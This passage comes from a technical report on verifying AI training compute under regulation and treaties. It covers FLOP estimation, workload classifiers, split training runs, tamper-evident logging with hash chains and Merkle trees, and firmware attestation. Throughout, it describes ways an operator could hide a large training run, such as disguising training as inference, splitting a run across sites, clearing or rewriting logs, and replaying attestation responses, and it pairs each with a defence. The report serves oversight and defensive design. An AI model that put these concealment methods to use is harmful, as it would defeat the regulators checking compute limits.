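This matches the estimate from chip-hours at 40 per cent utilisation. If the developer had declared only half as many tokens, the formula would give 2.4 × 10^25, which implies 20 per cent utilisation, and readings of 40 per cent would contradict the declaration. The comparison is useful only if the readings and the declaration come from separate sources, since a company that controls both can make them agree. For mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, the verifier has to put the number of parameters used per token into the formula.

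### Number formats and repeated work

Peak speed depends on the number format, and so does any total calculated from utilisation. AI chips typically work about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones. For the same cluster and the same 60 days, the difference looks like this:

| Utilisation | Total in 16-bit arithmetic (FLOP) | Total in 8-bit arithmetic (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 34% | 4.1 × 10^25 | 8.1 × 10^25 |
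| 40% | 4.8 × 10^25 | 9.6 × 10^25 |
| 45% | 5.4 × 10^25 | 1.07 × 10^26 |
| 100% | 1.2 × 10^26 | 2.4 × 10^26 |

The first row uses the utilisation that Heim and colleagues assume in one of their examples. In 8-bit arithmetic, the run crosses 10^26 operations at 42 per cent utilisation, which is plausible for a well-run cluster. A verifier who knew the chip-hours and a utilisation of 45 per cent would still need to know the number format to tell whether the run crossed the threshold. The EU definition of a floating-point operation quoted earlier does not distinguish between formats, so an 8-bit operation presumably counts as much as a 16-bit one. DCGM's separate activity measures for different formats would help. Many runs mix formats, so the verifier would have to calculate a total for each format and add them.

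Recomputation makes the hardware readings higher than the formula predicts. The backward pass needs intermediate results from the forward pass, but storing them all takes a lot of memory, so developers often discard some and calculate them again when needed. Repeating the whole forward pass raises the operations per parameter per token from six to eight, so the chips in the example would perform 6.4 × 10^25 operations. The readings would show about 54 per cent utilisation, while the formula would imply 40 per cent. A verifier who did not know about the recomputation might suspect a hidden job. Repeating work after a crash has a similar effect.

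The extra third can push a run over a threshold of 10^26, since a run that comes to 8 × 10^25 by the formula comes to 1.07 × 10^26 with full recomputation. The difference is slightly larger than the 30 per cent error that the European Commission's guidelines allow, so a rule should specify which of the two totals it means.

### Showing that no large run took place

Compute accounting follows the same logic as Shavit's scheme. If verified work accounts for nearly all the chip-hours, too few remain for a forbidden training run. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a version in which the data centre keeps a registry of what its chips did and the verifier checks the entries, perhaps by re-running some of the declared work.

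Suppose the operator of the 9,216-GPU cluster claims that no run in a different 60-day period exceeded 10^25 operations, the EU threshold. The registry might look like this:

| Declared use | Chip-hours (millions) | FLOP at 16-bit peak | FLOP at 40% utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three equal training runs | 4.50 | 4.1 × 10^25 | 1.6 × 10^25 |
| Serving customers | 7.00 | 6.3 × 10^25 | 2.5 × 10^25 |
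| Idle or under repair | 1.27 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 4.6 × 10^24 |
| No explanation | 0.50 | 4.5 × 10^24 | 1.8 × 10^24 |

The unexplained chip-hours are too few to hide a run of 10^25 operations, even in 8-bit arithmetic at peak speed. Power readings can confirm the idle hours. Each of the three training runs used about 5.4 × 10^24 operations at 40 per cent utilisation, which is below the limit if they produced three separate models. If they were successive stages of one model, the total is 1.6 × 10^25 and the claim is false. Checkpoint hashes could again help show whether the runs trained one model or three.

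The main uncertainty is the 7 million chip-hours of customer service. If the operator had used them for training at 40 per cent utilisation, they would have been enough for a run two and a half times the limit. The accounting is therefore reliable only if the verifier can confirm that these hours went to inference, the use of a finished model to produce answers. Scher and Thiergart expect this to be difficult against a well-resourced state.

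They think an especially promising alternative is to limit the speed of the connections between groups of chips. A group of 128 chips, for example, could have fast internal connections but a slow connection to everything else. The slow connection would carry text for customers but not the much larger volume of data that chips exchange during training. The verifier would then check cables and switches and have less need to interpret the chips' behaviour, although inspectors would need access to the building.

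### Telling training from other work

Workload classification means using a chip's readings to infer what kind of job it was running. Governance papers tend to cite an accuracy of 95 per cent on data from the MIT Supercloud, a research computing centre. Ansari describes this as accuracy in identifying AI training, but the experiment tested something else.

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge*, released readings from 3,430 neural network training jobs that they had run and labelled themselves, using servers with two NVIDIA V100 GPUs each. The challenge was to identify which of 26 network designs a job used from about a minute of seven GPU readings, such as utilisation, memory, temperature and power. Their best method was right 93 per cent of the time. Weiss, McDonald and colleagues (2022), in *An Evaluation of Low Overhead Time Series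 Preprocessing Techniques*, summarised each whole recording instead of using a single minute, and were right more than 95 per cent of the time.

These data contained no inference, so the result cannot show that a classifier can separate inference from training. The 95 per cent figure may also be too high even for the task the researchers set. Weiss and colleagues appear to have divided 19,481 GPU recordings at random between building the classifier and testing it. A job on several GPUs produced several recordings, which were probably similar, so the test likely included jobs that had also been used to build the classifier. Nobody was trying to disguise a job, either. Heim and colleagues add that real customers' software would vary more, and that even a 5 per cent error rate may be too high if each error could mean reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

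In 2026, Rahman and Tajdari ran a test much closer to the verifier's problem. They recorded nine readings a second apart during 1,404 runs of training, inference and non-AI work on nine models of GPU, and their classifier distinguished training from the other work with 98.2 per cent accuracy. Over five rounds, they also devised 20 families of disguises for training, such as lowering utilisation, imitating cryptocurrency mining and mixing training into inference, and rebuilt the classifier after each round. To estimate how well the classifier would handle a new disguise, they tested each family on a version trained without that family.

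Average accuracy on unfamiliar disguises was 95.2 per cent when the evader had no inside knowledge of the classifier. When the evader could study its internal workings, detection fell to between 43 and 87 per cent. The disguise that was hardest to detect combined inference with LoRA, a method that trains a small addition to an existing model. This disguise is less of a concern for a verifier looking for a run of 10^26 operations, because LoRA is mainly used to adapt existing models. Mixing in other work also slows the hidden run. A developer who gave a hidden run a tenth of the 9,216-GPU cluster's time could perform at most 1.2 × 10^25 16-bit operations for it in 60 days.

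The classifier wrongly flagged about 3 per cent of non-training work as training. At that rate, the 7 million chip-hours of customer service in the registry would produce about 210,000 chip-hours of false alarms. A verifier could not investigate every alarm, but might look for jobs with far more alarms than usual. This would work better against long runs. A classifier that caught only 43 per cent of the readings from a disguised run would still flag that run much more often than honest work, if the detections were spread over the whole job.

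Two limits make it hard to apply these results to a real site. First, the largest machines in the tests had eight GPUs. The multi-GPU disguises were easier to catch, with detection of at least 99.6 per cent, but nobody knows whether this holds for thousands of GPUs. Second, Rahman and Tajdari assume that the operator cannot forge the readings. Gargiulo and Kulp's *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) and Kimpson's *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) avoid that assumption by measuring the current to a GPU with an external probe, but each tested only one GPU.

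### Runs split between sites

A developer can keep each site's total accurate but low by splitting a training run across sites. Three clusters like the one in the example, each working at 40 per cent utilisation in 16-bit arithmetic, would together perform 1.4 × 10^26 operations, but each site's records would show only 4.8 × 10^25. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) calls this compute structuring. Heim and colleagues compare it to splitting a bank transfer to stay below a reporting limit.

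In the parallel version, each site trains a copy of the model on different data, and the sites periodically combine their changes. Older methods required very frequent exchanges, but newer ones need far fewer. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* cites INTELLECT-1, a model trained over the internet, whose sites synchronised only once every 38 minutes. For the example model, a full set of changes at two bytes per parameter is 800 gigabytes. Sending that every 38 minutes takes an average of about 2.8 gigabits per second, which is modest for a large data centre and might not stand out from its other traffic. Matching the timing and destination of the transfers would reveal more, but cloud companies would have to share information, and a developer could vary the timing to hide the pattern.

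A developer can also train at one cloud company for a month and then move the checkpoint to another, which leaves no regular traffic to detect. Heim and colleagues recommend that cloud companies record the rate of computation as well as the total, because a customer who uses chips at the rate of a very large run stands out even if the total stays below the threshold.

Small sites make the problem harder. Scher and Thiergart warn that sites with around 5,000 chips might jointly carry out a large run, so a treaty may have to cover fairly small data centres. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) modelled training on groups of chips below a proposed reporting threshold. It recommends tracking chips and requiring owners to register any cluster whose total speed or total chip memory exceeds a limit. The memory limit would cover a cluster that is too slow to exceed the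 speed limit but has enough memory to hold a large model.

### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning mixes training with inference. The model generates answers to problems, a program or another model scores them, and the developer updates the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Generating an answer is inference and takes about two operations per parameter per token, while updating the model takes about six.

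Suppose the model with 4 × 10^11 parameters generates 10^13 tokens of answers, and the developer uses a tenth of them for updates. Generating the answers takes 8 × 10^24 operations and the updates take 2.4 × 10^24. The total is 1.04 × 10^25, just above the EU threshold, but the updates alone are less than a quarter of that threshold. California's law counts reinforcement learning towards a model's total, but a verifier would still need to know whether that includes generating the answers. Chip-hours are also a poorer guide to compute here, because models generate one token at a time, which tends to leave much of a chip's arithmetic capacity unused. Assuming 40 per cent utilisation for the whole process would probably overstate the total.

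Writing answers and updating the model may run as separate jobs on separate servers, and the scheduler might list the writing as ordinary customer service. Updates seem to leave a trace when both jobs run on the same chips. Rahman and Tajdari tested models that kept learning while they served requests, as well as training diluted by inference, and detected 87 to 100 per cent of these cases without prior examples of the particular disguise. Servers that only write answers never perform an update, so a classifier would correctly label their work as inference. Whether that work belongs in the training total depends on whether the answers were later used for updates, which chip readings do not record.

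## How does a log show that it has been altered?

Management controllers keep event logs, but an administrator can usually empty them. NVIDIA's *System Logs*, a manual for the controller on the company's BlueField network cards, gives a Redfish command that clears the log. When the log fills up, new entries overwrite old ones. An administrator can also lower the maximum number of entries, which makes the controller delete any that no longer fit. A technician can use these features to start a clean log after repairing a fault, but an operator could also use them to remove evidence.

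Some controllers also record what administrators do. Singh's *Audit trail management in enterprise baseboard management controller (eBMC)* describes IBM's version, which records each Redfish command that changes something, who sent it and whether it succeeded. On a controller with both features, clearing the event log would presumably leave an entry in this audit trail. But the trail is a file on the controller, which deletes it when it reaches 10 megabytes. IBM's sample entry is about 300 bytes long, so an administrator could erase an incriminating entry by sending roughly 30,000 harmless commands. Someone who had replaced the controller's software could edit the file directly.

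Cryptography can make sure that somebody notices when a log has been deleted, but it cannot stop the deletion. Schneier and Kelsey (1998) point out in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines* that preventing deletion takes write-once hardware, such as a recordable disc or a paper printout.

### Chaining the entries

The simplest remedy is a hash chain. For each new entry, the logging software combines the entry with the previous chain value and hashes the two together:

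new chain value = H(previous chain value, new entry)

H is a hash function such as SHA-256, which is too complicated to work by hand. A simpler rule that shows the principle is to multiply the previous chain value by 7, add the new entry and keep the last three digits. Suppose a GPU's power readings over five minutes are 688, 691, 690, 687 and 689 watts, and the operator later changes the third to 64 watts so that the GPU looks idle.

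| Entry | Original reading | Chain value | Reading after the change | Chain value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 688 | 688 | 688 | 688 |
| 2 | 691 | 507 | 691 | 507 |
| 3 | 690 | 239 | **64** | 613 |
| 4 | 687 | 360 | 687 | 978 |
| 5 | 689 | 209 | 689 | 535 |

In the original log, the third chain value comes from 507 × 7 + 690 = 4,239, which leaves 239. After the change, it comes from 507 × 7 + 64 = 3,613, which leaves 613. The difference carries into every later value, so the chain ends at 535 instead of 209. Deleting the third entry would make the chain end at 341. A verifier who wrote down 209 at the time can redo the sums and see that the readings have changed.

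The toy rule is easy to cheat. If the operator also changes the fourth reading to 69 watts, the fourth step gives 613 × 7 + 69 = 4,360, which leaves 360, the same chain value as in the original log. The chain then ends at 209 again, and the verifier accepts two false readings. With SHA-256, nobody knows a practical way to find a second change that cancels out the first.

Even with SHA-256, the operator can change the third reading, recalculate everything after it and claim that the log always ended at 535. The verifier can detect this only if it already has its own copy of the original final value. *Post-Quantum-Resilient Audit Evidence for Long-Lived Regulated Systems* (2025) describes auditors comparing their final values to check whether they have seen the same log.

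### Signed checkpoints and erased keys

A checkpoint is a short signed statement of the latest chain value, the number of entries so far and the time. If the verifier receives one every hour, the operator can rewrite at most the last hour of the log without detection. In a dispute, the signature stops the operator from denying that the checkpoint came from its logger.

Schneier and Kelsey note that none of this would be necessary if the logger had a fast, reliable connection to a trusted machine, since it could send every entry there immediately. A developer is unlikely to want its full logs on a regulator's computer, so checkpoints are probably the more realistic arrangement. They leave the most recent entries exposed, and Schneier and Kelsey designed a scheme to protect those:

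1. Before the log starts, the logger and a trusted party share a secret key.
2. For each entry, the logger uses the current key to compute a message authentication code (MAC) for the latest chain value. Only someone with the key can compute the right code.
3. The logger hashes the key to make the next one, then permanently erases the old key.
4. The trusted party kept the original key, so it can work out all the later keys and check every code.

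Suppose an intruder takes over the logger at 14:40, and the last checkpoint was at 14:00. The intruder finds the key for the next entry but cannot reverse the hash to get the earlier keys, so if they change any entry from those 40 minutes, its code will no longer match. Cryptographers call this property forward security.

The scheme fits compute verification imperfectly because it assumes that the logger is honest until an intruder arrives. An operator who controlled the logger from the first day could copy each key before the software erased it. *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) instead assumes that the logger is never trustworthy and relies on outsiders to check it regularly. That assumption seems safer here. Erasing keys would still help against hackers, and against an operator who had not yet broken into the hardware holding the keys.

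A regulator trusted with the secret key can also compute valid codes, so an operator accused of tampering could blame the regulator. *VCT* (2026) credits Holt's Logcrypt system with combining forward security and public verification. Public verification lets outsiders check the log without a secret that would let them forge it, which would suit a treaty between countries that distrust each other.

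### Checking one entry among 796 million

The 9,216-GPU cluster in the earlier example would produce a large log. If each GPU reports once a minute for 60 days, the log contains:

9,216 GPUs × 86,400 minutes ≈ 796 million entries

A log of 800 million entries at 200 bytes each takes up about 160 gigabytes, which fits on a single drive. But to check one entry in a hash chain, a verifier has to compute every hash between that entry and a checkpoint. If the only checkpoint is at the end of the log, this takes about 400 million hashes on average, or nearly 13 gigabytes of data.

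A Merkle tree makes the check much smaller. The logger hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs, and continues until a single hash, the root, is left. For the five power readings, the tree looks like this:

```
               root
              /    \
         H(1-4)     H5
        /      \
    H(1-2)    H(3-4)
    /   \     /   \
   H1   H2   H3   H4
```

The checkpoint now contains the root instead of a chain value. To give an inclusion proof, which shows that the third reading is in the log, the operator supplies the reading and the hashes H4, H(1-2) and H5. The verifier hashes the reading to get H3, combines it with H4 to get H(3-4), then combines that with H(1-2) and finally with H5 to reach the root. If the operator has changed the reading to 64 watts, the result will not match the root in the checkpoint.

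Doubling the length of the log adds only one hash to an inclusion proof. The cluster's log has 796 million entries, which is less than 2^30, so a proof needs about 30 hashes, or 960 bytes at 32 bytes each. If the GPUs reported every second instead of every minute, the log would grow to nearly 48 billion entries, but a proof would need only 36 hashes.

Crosby and Wallach built a prototype and tested it on four million entries from their department's server logs, repeated 20 times to make 80 million. A typical proof was about 3 kilobytes, compared with 800 megabytes for a hash chain. Their proofs were larger than the calculation above suggests, partly because they included labels for searching the log.

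Speed should not be a problem at one reading a minute, or about 154 entries a second for the whole cluster. The 2009 prototype handled 1,750 entries a second on one processor core while signing a new root after each entry, or an estimated 10,500 if other hardware did the signing. It could reach 38,000 if other machines also calculated the roots and answered the auditors. A site with 50,000 chips reporting every second would exceed that limit and probably need several linked logs, which Crosby and Wallach left for future work. More recently, *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging* (Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues, 2025) presented a high-performance design for computer audit logs.

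Size becomes a serious problem if the log has to describe the calculations themselves. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) estimates that recording each routine an AI chip runs would take about 10 kilobytes a second per chip. For the example cluster, that is about 480 terabytes in 60 days, roughly 3,000 times the size of the power-reading log.

### Showing that the log has only grown

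An inclusion proof ties an entry to one checkpoint. The verifier also needs a consistency proof, which shows that each new checkpoint covers the same history as the last, with new entries added at the end.

Suppose the five-entry log grows to eight entries. The operator supplies H(1-4), H5, H6 and H(7-8). The verifier uses H(1-4) and H5 to calculate the old root, then uses all four hashes to calculate the new one. If both results match their checkpoints, the first five entries are the same in both logs. The verifier does not have to see any of the entries.

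In Crosby and Wallach's design, a consistency proof for the cluster's log would need at most about 60 hashes, or 1,920 bytes. A verifier with 1,440 hourly checkpoints could therefore check every consecutive pair with less than 3 megabytes of proofs. Checking them all matters because, as Crosby and Wallach stress, an operator that knows nobody will check a particular checkpoint can tamper with the entries that only that checkpoint covers.

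Certificate Transparency, a public system of logs for the certificates that browsers use to confirm they have reached the right website, uses Merkle trees. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, describes a design that lets anyone audit the logs and notice a suspicious certificate. A log issues signed timestamps for certificates. If it later cannot prove that it contains one of those certificates, the IETF's 2021 draft of the standard treats this as evidence that the log is malfunctioning. The same rule would help a compute verifier. An operator who issued a receipt in March for a log entry but could not produce an inclusion proof in June would fail the check, even if nobody else had a copy of the entry.

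### Witnesses outside the operator's control

AWS, Amazon's cloud service, gives customers hashes for checking whether its CloudTrail activity logs have been changed. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), which proposes tamper-evident records for AI agents, points out that this check requires trusting AWS and fails when the operator is a party to the dispute. A data-centre operator whose compute claim is under investigation is such a party, so it has to send its checkpoints to someone else.

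Sending a log to one outsider may not be enough, because the operator can keep two logs. Suppose a developer rents 2,000 servers from a cloud company to train a model. To support its bill, the company gives the developer a log that shows the training, but it gives the regulator a log that shows the same servers idle. Each log has valid signatures and passes its own consistency checks.

The regulator and the developer can detect the cheating by comparing checkpoints. Two signed checkpoints with the same number of entries and different roots prove that the operator kept two versions. But in this example the developer may be willing to keep quiet, so people with no stake in the deception need to make the comparison. Witnesses are organisations that collect checkpoints, check that each follows from the last and compare them with one another. They could be audit firms, universities or agencies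 in other countries. They see only hashes, counts and times, so the operator reveals little to them. Crosby and Wallach's design needs at least one honest auditor. Alternatively, the operator can publish its checkpoints where everyone will see the same version.

Some systems use a blockchain for this, which is a shared record maintained by many computers. *Lightweight Tamper-Evident Log Integrity Verification for IoT Edge Environments* (2026) says that two such systems protect strongly against later denial, but criticizes the delay and the network of machines they require. Both drawbacks would matter much less if the blockchain recorded one checkpoint an hour instead of every log entry. Still, a handful of witnesses who distrust each other would probably serve the same purpose with a simpler system.

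Schneier and Kelsey suggest having machines record each other's chain values, so that anyone changing one log would also have to change the others. In an AI cluster, the controllers in one rack could record values from the next. This would make tampering harder for a hacker who had broken into a few machines, but an operator who controlled the whole cluster could still change every log unless some of the linked machines belonged to another organisation.

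Some sensitive sites may have no outside network connection. Schneier and Kelsey describe setting up a log by courier, or by reading about 22 digits over the telephone. A site could send hourly checkpoints in a similar way, although it would probably send them less often if it relied on couriers.

### Deleted endings, false clocks and restored backups

Removing the end of a log leaves a shorter log with no broken links. An operator could delete everything after the 14:00 checkpoint and claim that the logger crashed. In Schneier and Kelsey's scheme, a logger that shuts down normally writes a closing entry and erases its last key, so a log without a closing entry ended abnormally. The logger also exchanges messages with the trusted party when it starts the log, so someone who deletes the whole log cannot credibly claim that it never existed.

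Heartbeats, which are entries written at fixed intervals even when there is nothing to report, make missing periods visible. The power readings already do this for the GPUs, since the verifier expects 9,216 of them each minute. Job records need separate heartbeats. Without them, a scheduler that starts no jobs for three days might produce no entries, and the verifier could not tell whether the scheduler had been idle or its entries had been deleted.

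Clocks are another weak point, because the operator usually sets them. If every clock at a site ran a fifth slow, a 60-day run would appear to last 48 days, and its chip-hours would fall by the same proportion. The energy counters might reveal this, since a GPU drawing 680 watts would appear to draw 850. The verifier can check the timing more dependably with its own clock. When it receives a checkpoint, it knows that the entries covered already existed. It can then send back a random number for the logger to put in its next entry, which shows that later entries were written after the number was sent. With an hourly exchange, the operator can misstate when an entry was written by about an hour at most, and the errors cannot add up over 60 days. In Schneier and Kelsey's links between machines, the receiving machine similarly compares the sender's timestamp with its own clock and records an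 error if they disagree.

An operator can also alter a log by restoring a backup. It could save a controller's entire state at noon, run a training job until evening, restore the saved copy and let the controller record an idle afternoon. Erasing old keys does not prevent this, because the backup contains the noon key. But if a witness received a checkpoint at 15:00, the witness can detect the change, because the new log branches off at noon and no consistency proof can connect it to that checkpoint.

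When a controller is out of contact with witnesses, it needs hardware that can't be reset by restoring a backup, such as a monotonic counter. This is a stored number that can go up but never down, even if the power fails. If the logger raises the counter for every checkpoint and includes the new value in that checkpoint, a restored log will have a gap in the numbers where checkpoints were deleted.

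Such a counter is hard to build because, as O'Gara and colleagues explain, memory that survives a power cut is slow to write and wears out with frequent use. For fast-changing values, such as a count of arithmetic operations, they suggest saving the number about once an hour, with a capacitor to power a final save if the electricity fails. They warn that an attacker might time a power cut to interrupt the save. Another of their options is to round the number up whenever the chip restarts. This seems attractive for compute accounting, because cutting the power would then raise the operator's recorded total. They also note that AI chips already have performance counters for operations and memory accesses, but users can reset them. A log that relied on these counters would need to record every reset.

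### Gaps from real outages

Honest operators' logs will have gaps too, because controllers restart after firmware updates, cables fail, and storage fills up. No large site will pass if the verifier treats every gap as cheating. But ignoring gaps would let an operator switch off logging whenever it wants to do something forbidden.

A reasonable compromise is to treat a gap in the log like the unexplained chip-hours in the registry and assume that the chips ran at peak speed. At the peak speed from the earlier example, one NVL72 rack could perform at most 3.9 × 10^21 operations during a six-hour gap, which is negligible against a threshold of 10^26. For a day-long gap across the whole cluster, the maximum would be 2 × 10^24, or 2 per cent of the threshold.

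The running energy totals can often further narrow down what a GPU was doing during a gap in the log. For example, a rise of only 0.38 kilowatt-hours over six hours would suggest that the GPU was idle. This works when the network or the collection software failed but the counter kept running. If the controller still has the readings, the logger can add them late, recording both when they were measured and when they were written. The operator should also have to record the cause of an outage as soon as logging resumes, before it knows which gaps the verifier will ask about.

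### Opening part of a log

During the quarter, the operator can send only the checkpoints and keep the entries. At the end of the quarter, the verifier might pick 500 entries at random, and the operator would supply those entries along with about 480 kilobytes of inclusion proofs. The verifier has to choose after receiving the checkpoints, because an operator who knew the choice in advance could falsify all the other entries.

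Inclusion proofs can leak neighbouring entries. In the five-entry example, the proof for the third reading includes H4, the hash of a single power reading. If readings are whole numbers from 0 to 1,000 watts, anyone who receives H4 can hash all 1,001 possibilities and see which one matches. The standard fix is to attach a long random number to each entry before hashing it, and to reveal that number only when revealing the entry itself.

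In Schneier and Kelsey's scheme, the logger encrypts each entry with a separate key, and a reader receives keys only for the types of entry it may see. A regulator might get the keys for inventory and power entries, while an auditor under a confidentiality agreement could also read job records. For a compute log, the prover would probably want to control the release of these keys itself.

When the operator chooses which entries to show, the verifier also needs to know that no relevant entry is missing. Crosby and Wallach solve this by labeling the entries and combining the labels up the tree. In one of their examples, the label is the value of a bank transaction, and each branch carries the highest value below it. A job log could use chip-hours instead. If the verifier asked for all jobs above 100,000 chip-hours, the operator would open those entries and show that no unopened branch had a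 maximum above that figure. A long run that restarted several times would appear as several smaller jobs, so the label might need to be the running total for the model. The verifier would also have to inspect some of the unopened branches, since the operator could have given one a false maximum.

The same labels let an operator delete old data and prove that it kept what it had to keep. When Crosby and Wallach simulated deleting everything except the entries from a single server, this removed 98 per cent of the entries and 95 per cent of the tree. An operator could discard minute-by-minute readings after a year while keeping job records and daily energy totals. Any check that relies on those readings has to take place before they are discarded.

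A developer might also worry about when the verifier sees the data. Petrie and Aarne suggest keeping logs on site and opening them only after an incident, like an aircraft's flight recorder, or giving regulators access after a delay, when the information is less commercially sensitive. Delayed access would not work well for a rule meant to stop a training run in progress.

Even when a log's contents are hidden, the number and timing of its entries can reveal information. If each GPU writes one entry a minute, the entry count in a checkpoint reveals the number of GPUs. If the scheduler writes an entry whenever a job starts or stops, the timing of new entries reveals how often the developer launches runs. In Schneier and Kelsey's format, the type of each entry is also readable, so someone with the encrypted log could count the job records. O'Gara and colleagues worry that leaks of this general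 kind could intensify competition between AI developers. Writing entries of equal size on a fixed schedule, with dummy entries as needed, would hide most of the pattern but require extra storage. The site's overall size would be harder to hide, but the verifier needs to know it anyway.

### Entries that were false when written

All these methods detect changes to an entry after the operator has committed to it. Like signatures, they cannot detect an entry that was false from the start, and that entry will have a valid inclusion proof for as long as the log exists. In a mailing-list message quoted in *Interesting bit of a quote* (Travis H., 2006), Kelsey likewise says that such logs work only if the machine does not falsify entries when it writes them.

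Hourly checkpoints make lying riskier because they commit an operator to any false readings within the hour, before it knows what other evidence the regulator will obtain. With an ordinary log, the operator can wait until the regulator asks for electricity bills and then adjust the power readings to fit.

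## How can a verifier tell which hardware and firmware produced a record?

A valid signature on a log entry shows only that someone used a particular private key, not what kind of device holds the key or what firmware the device was running. An operator could install BMC firmware that halves every power reading, and the BMC would sign the halved readings just as it had signed the correct ones.

Attestation is a signed statement from a device about its identity and the firmware it has loaded. The IETF's *RFC 9334* describes a general structure for attestation in which a verifier checks the evidence and a relying party uses the result to make a decision. A regulator could be the relying party and hire a laboratory as the verifier.

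### From a secret in a chip to a signed statement

Attestation starts from a root of trust, a component that everyone has to assume works correctly because nothing runs before it that could check it. It is usually a small processor whose first program is built permanently into the silicon. The factory also writes a secret number into the chip's fuses, tiny links that can't be reset once blown.

When the device starts, each program checks the next one before handing over control. There are two kinds of check, and many devices use both:

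- **Secure boot** refuses unapproved firmware. The device checks the manufacturer's signature on the next program and will not run it if the signature is wrong.
- **Measured boot** records what the device loaded. The device hashes the next program and stores the hash, known as a measurement, but does not block the program.

Suppose an operator reinstalls a two-year-old version of a controller's firmware because that version has a flaw that allows log editing. Secure boot may accept the old version, since the manufacturer signed it. Measured boot would not stop it either, but the hash it records would let a verifier identify which version was running.

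Some devices also make their signing key depend on the firmware:

firmware key = F(device secret, hash of firmware)

F is a one-way function, so firmware cannot compute the device secret from its own key. Google's *Open Profile for DICE* describes a scheme of this kind that takes a 64-byte hash of the next program as one input. If the operator changes a single character of the firmware, the device derives a different key, and the altered firmware cannot sign as the original.

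The device also needs a key that stays the same when its firmware changes, such as the hardware identity key pair described in DMTF's *SPDM Specification*. The device uses its identity key to certify the firmware-dependent key, so a verifier can learn both which device signed the record and which firmware it was running.

### One exchange, step by step

SPDM (Security Protocol and Data Model) lets one component ask another to prove its identity and report its measurements. It is now also an international standard, ISO/IEC's *Security protocol and data model (SPDM) collection* (2026). Inside a server, the BMC usually sends the SPDM requests, and an outside program can use Redfish to start the process and collect the results. NVIDIA's *DPU BMC SPDM Attestation via Redfish* gives the commands for BlueField network cards. With the verifier's own checks added, the exchange goes like this:

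1. The verifier asks the BMC which components can attest. A BlueField card has two roots of trust, one for its processors and network hardware and one for its BMC.
2. The verifier requests a component's certificate chain. A certificate is a signed statement that a public key belongs to a particular device or organisation. Each certificate in the chain has a signature from the organisation or device above it, up to the manufacturer's own root certificate.
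3. The verifier sends a nonce, a random 32-byte number that it has never used before.
4. The component signs its measurements together with the nonce. This takes time, so the BMC first returns a task number, and the verifier checks back until the result is ready.
5. The verifier confirms that the chain ends at a root certificate it already holds, that the signature is valid and that the nonce is the one it sent.
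6. The verifier compares the measurements with a reference manifest, a signed list of the measurements that the manufacturer declares correct.

The last step might look like this for a network card. The values are invented, but NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* lists these three measurements, among others, for its ConnectX-8 cards.

| Measurement | From the device | In the manifest | Result |
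|---|---|---|---|
| Firmware version | 4.2.1 | 4.2.1 | Match |
| Hash of firmware | 9f3c… | 9f3c… | Match |
| Hash of configuration | 71b0… | e55a… | Mismatch |

After a mismatch, the verifier should not rely on the card's records until someone has explained the difference. The mismatch does not prove cheating, since the verifier may have the wrong manifest for that product.

Without the nonce, an operator could save a good response in January, change the firmware in February and send the saved response in June. To prevent this, the verifier has to choose the nonce. On the switch trays of NVIDIA's GB200 racks, one way of requesting measurements makes the nonce optional, and the BMC generates one if the user leaves it out. A verifier who later received a response with a BMC-generated nonce could not tell how old it was.

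The verifier also needs to check the manifest, because NVIDIA's format allows unsigned manifests, which an operator could write itself. NVIDIA includes only measurements that affect a device's security, so the comparison could miss a setting that changes how a card reports its power draw.

### What the management controller passes on

HPE's *iLO and the Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM)* describes how iLO, the company's BMC, authenticates plug-in cards and some storage drives. The feature is off by default because HPE does not expect every component to support SPDM. If an administrator turns it on, iLO records the result for each component in its security log and publishes it through Redfish. The administrator can choose whether a failed check stops the server from starting.

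This arrangement protects the server's owner from a counterfeit card, but an outside verifier needs to see the component's own signature. In HPE's sample response, a field called "SignedMeasurements" contains exactly four 48-byte hashes and no signature. The field is also identical with and without a nonce. These may be simplified examples, but a verifier that received such a response could not check it independently. It would have to trust iLO, which the operator controls, to have checked the signature.

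NVIDIA's design for the GB200 switch tray is more useful here. The tray has five roots of trust that answer SPDM requests: one each for the BMC, the main processor's startup firmware and a programmable chip, and two for the NVLink switch chips. Each signs with a key that only it can access. The BMC collects the responses, and NVIDIA notes that the outside verifier cannot see this step. That matters less when the signatures arrive intact, because the BMC can withhold a response but cannot change one without invalidating its signature.

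Because the results are signed, the verifier also does not need an account on the BMC. The verifier can send a nonce to the operator, who makes the request and returns the signed result.

The number of devices is still a burden. A GB200 rack has nine switch trays, so the 128-rack cluster in the earlier example would have 5,760 of these roots of trust in its switch trays alone. The BMC also cannot supply every measurement. A separate security chip measures the software that starts the tray's operating system, and the verifier has to obtain those measurements through the operating system.

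### Attesting an NVIDIA GPU

NVIDIA GPUs can attest as part of confidential computing, a mode that protects a customer's data from the company that runs the server. In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026) examined how this mode works on an H100. They inspected and modified the open parts of NVIDIA's software, intercepted its messages to the GPU and compared what they found with NVIDIA's patents and talks.

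The GPU has an identity key in its fuses. It derives an attestation key by combining a fused secret with measurements of its firmware, and certifies the attestation key with the identity key. The full chain has five certificates:

| Certificate | Where the verifier gets it |
|---|---|
| Attestation | The GPU |
| Device identity | The GPU |
| Provisioner | The NVIDIA driver |
| Model | The NVIDIA driver |
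| Root | The NVIDIA driver, but the verifier replaces it with its own copy |

The replacement prevents a compromised driver from supplying a false root certificate. The verifier then checks with an online NVIDIA service whether any certificate has been revoked. If none has, the verifier requests the attestation report, which contains 64 measurement records, and compares these records with manifests from another NVIDIA service.

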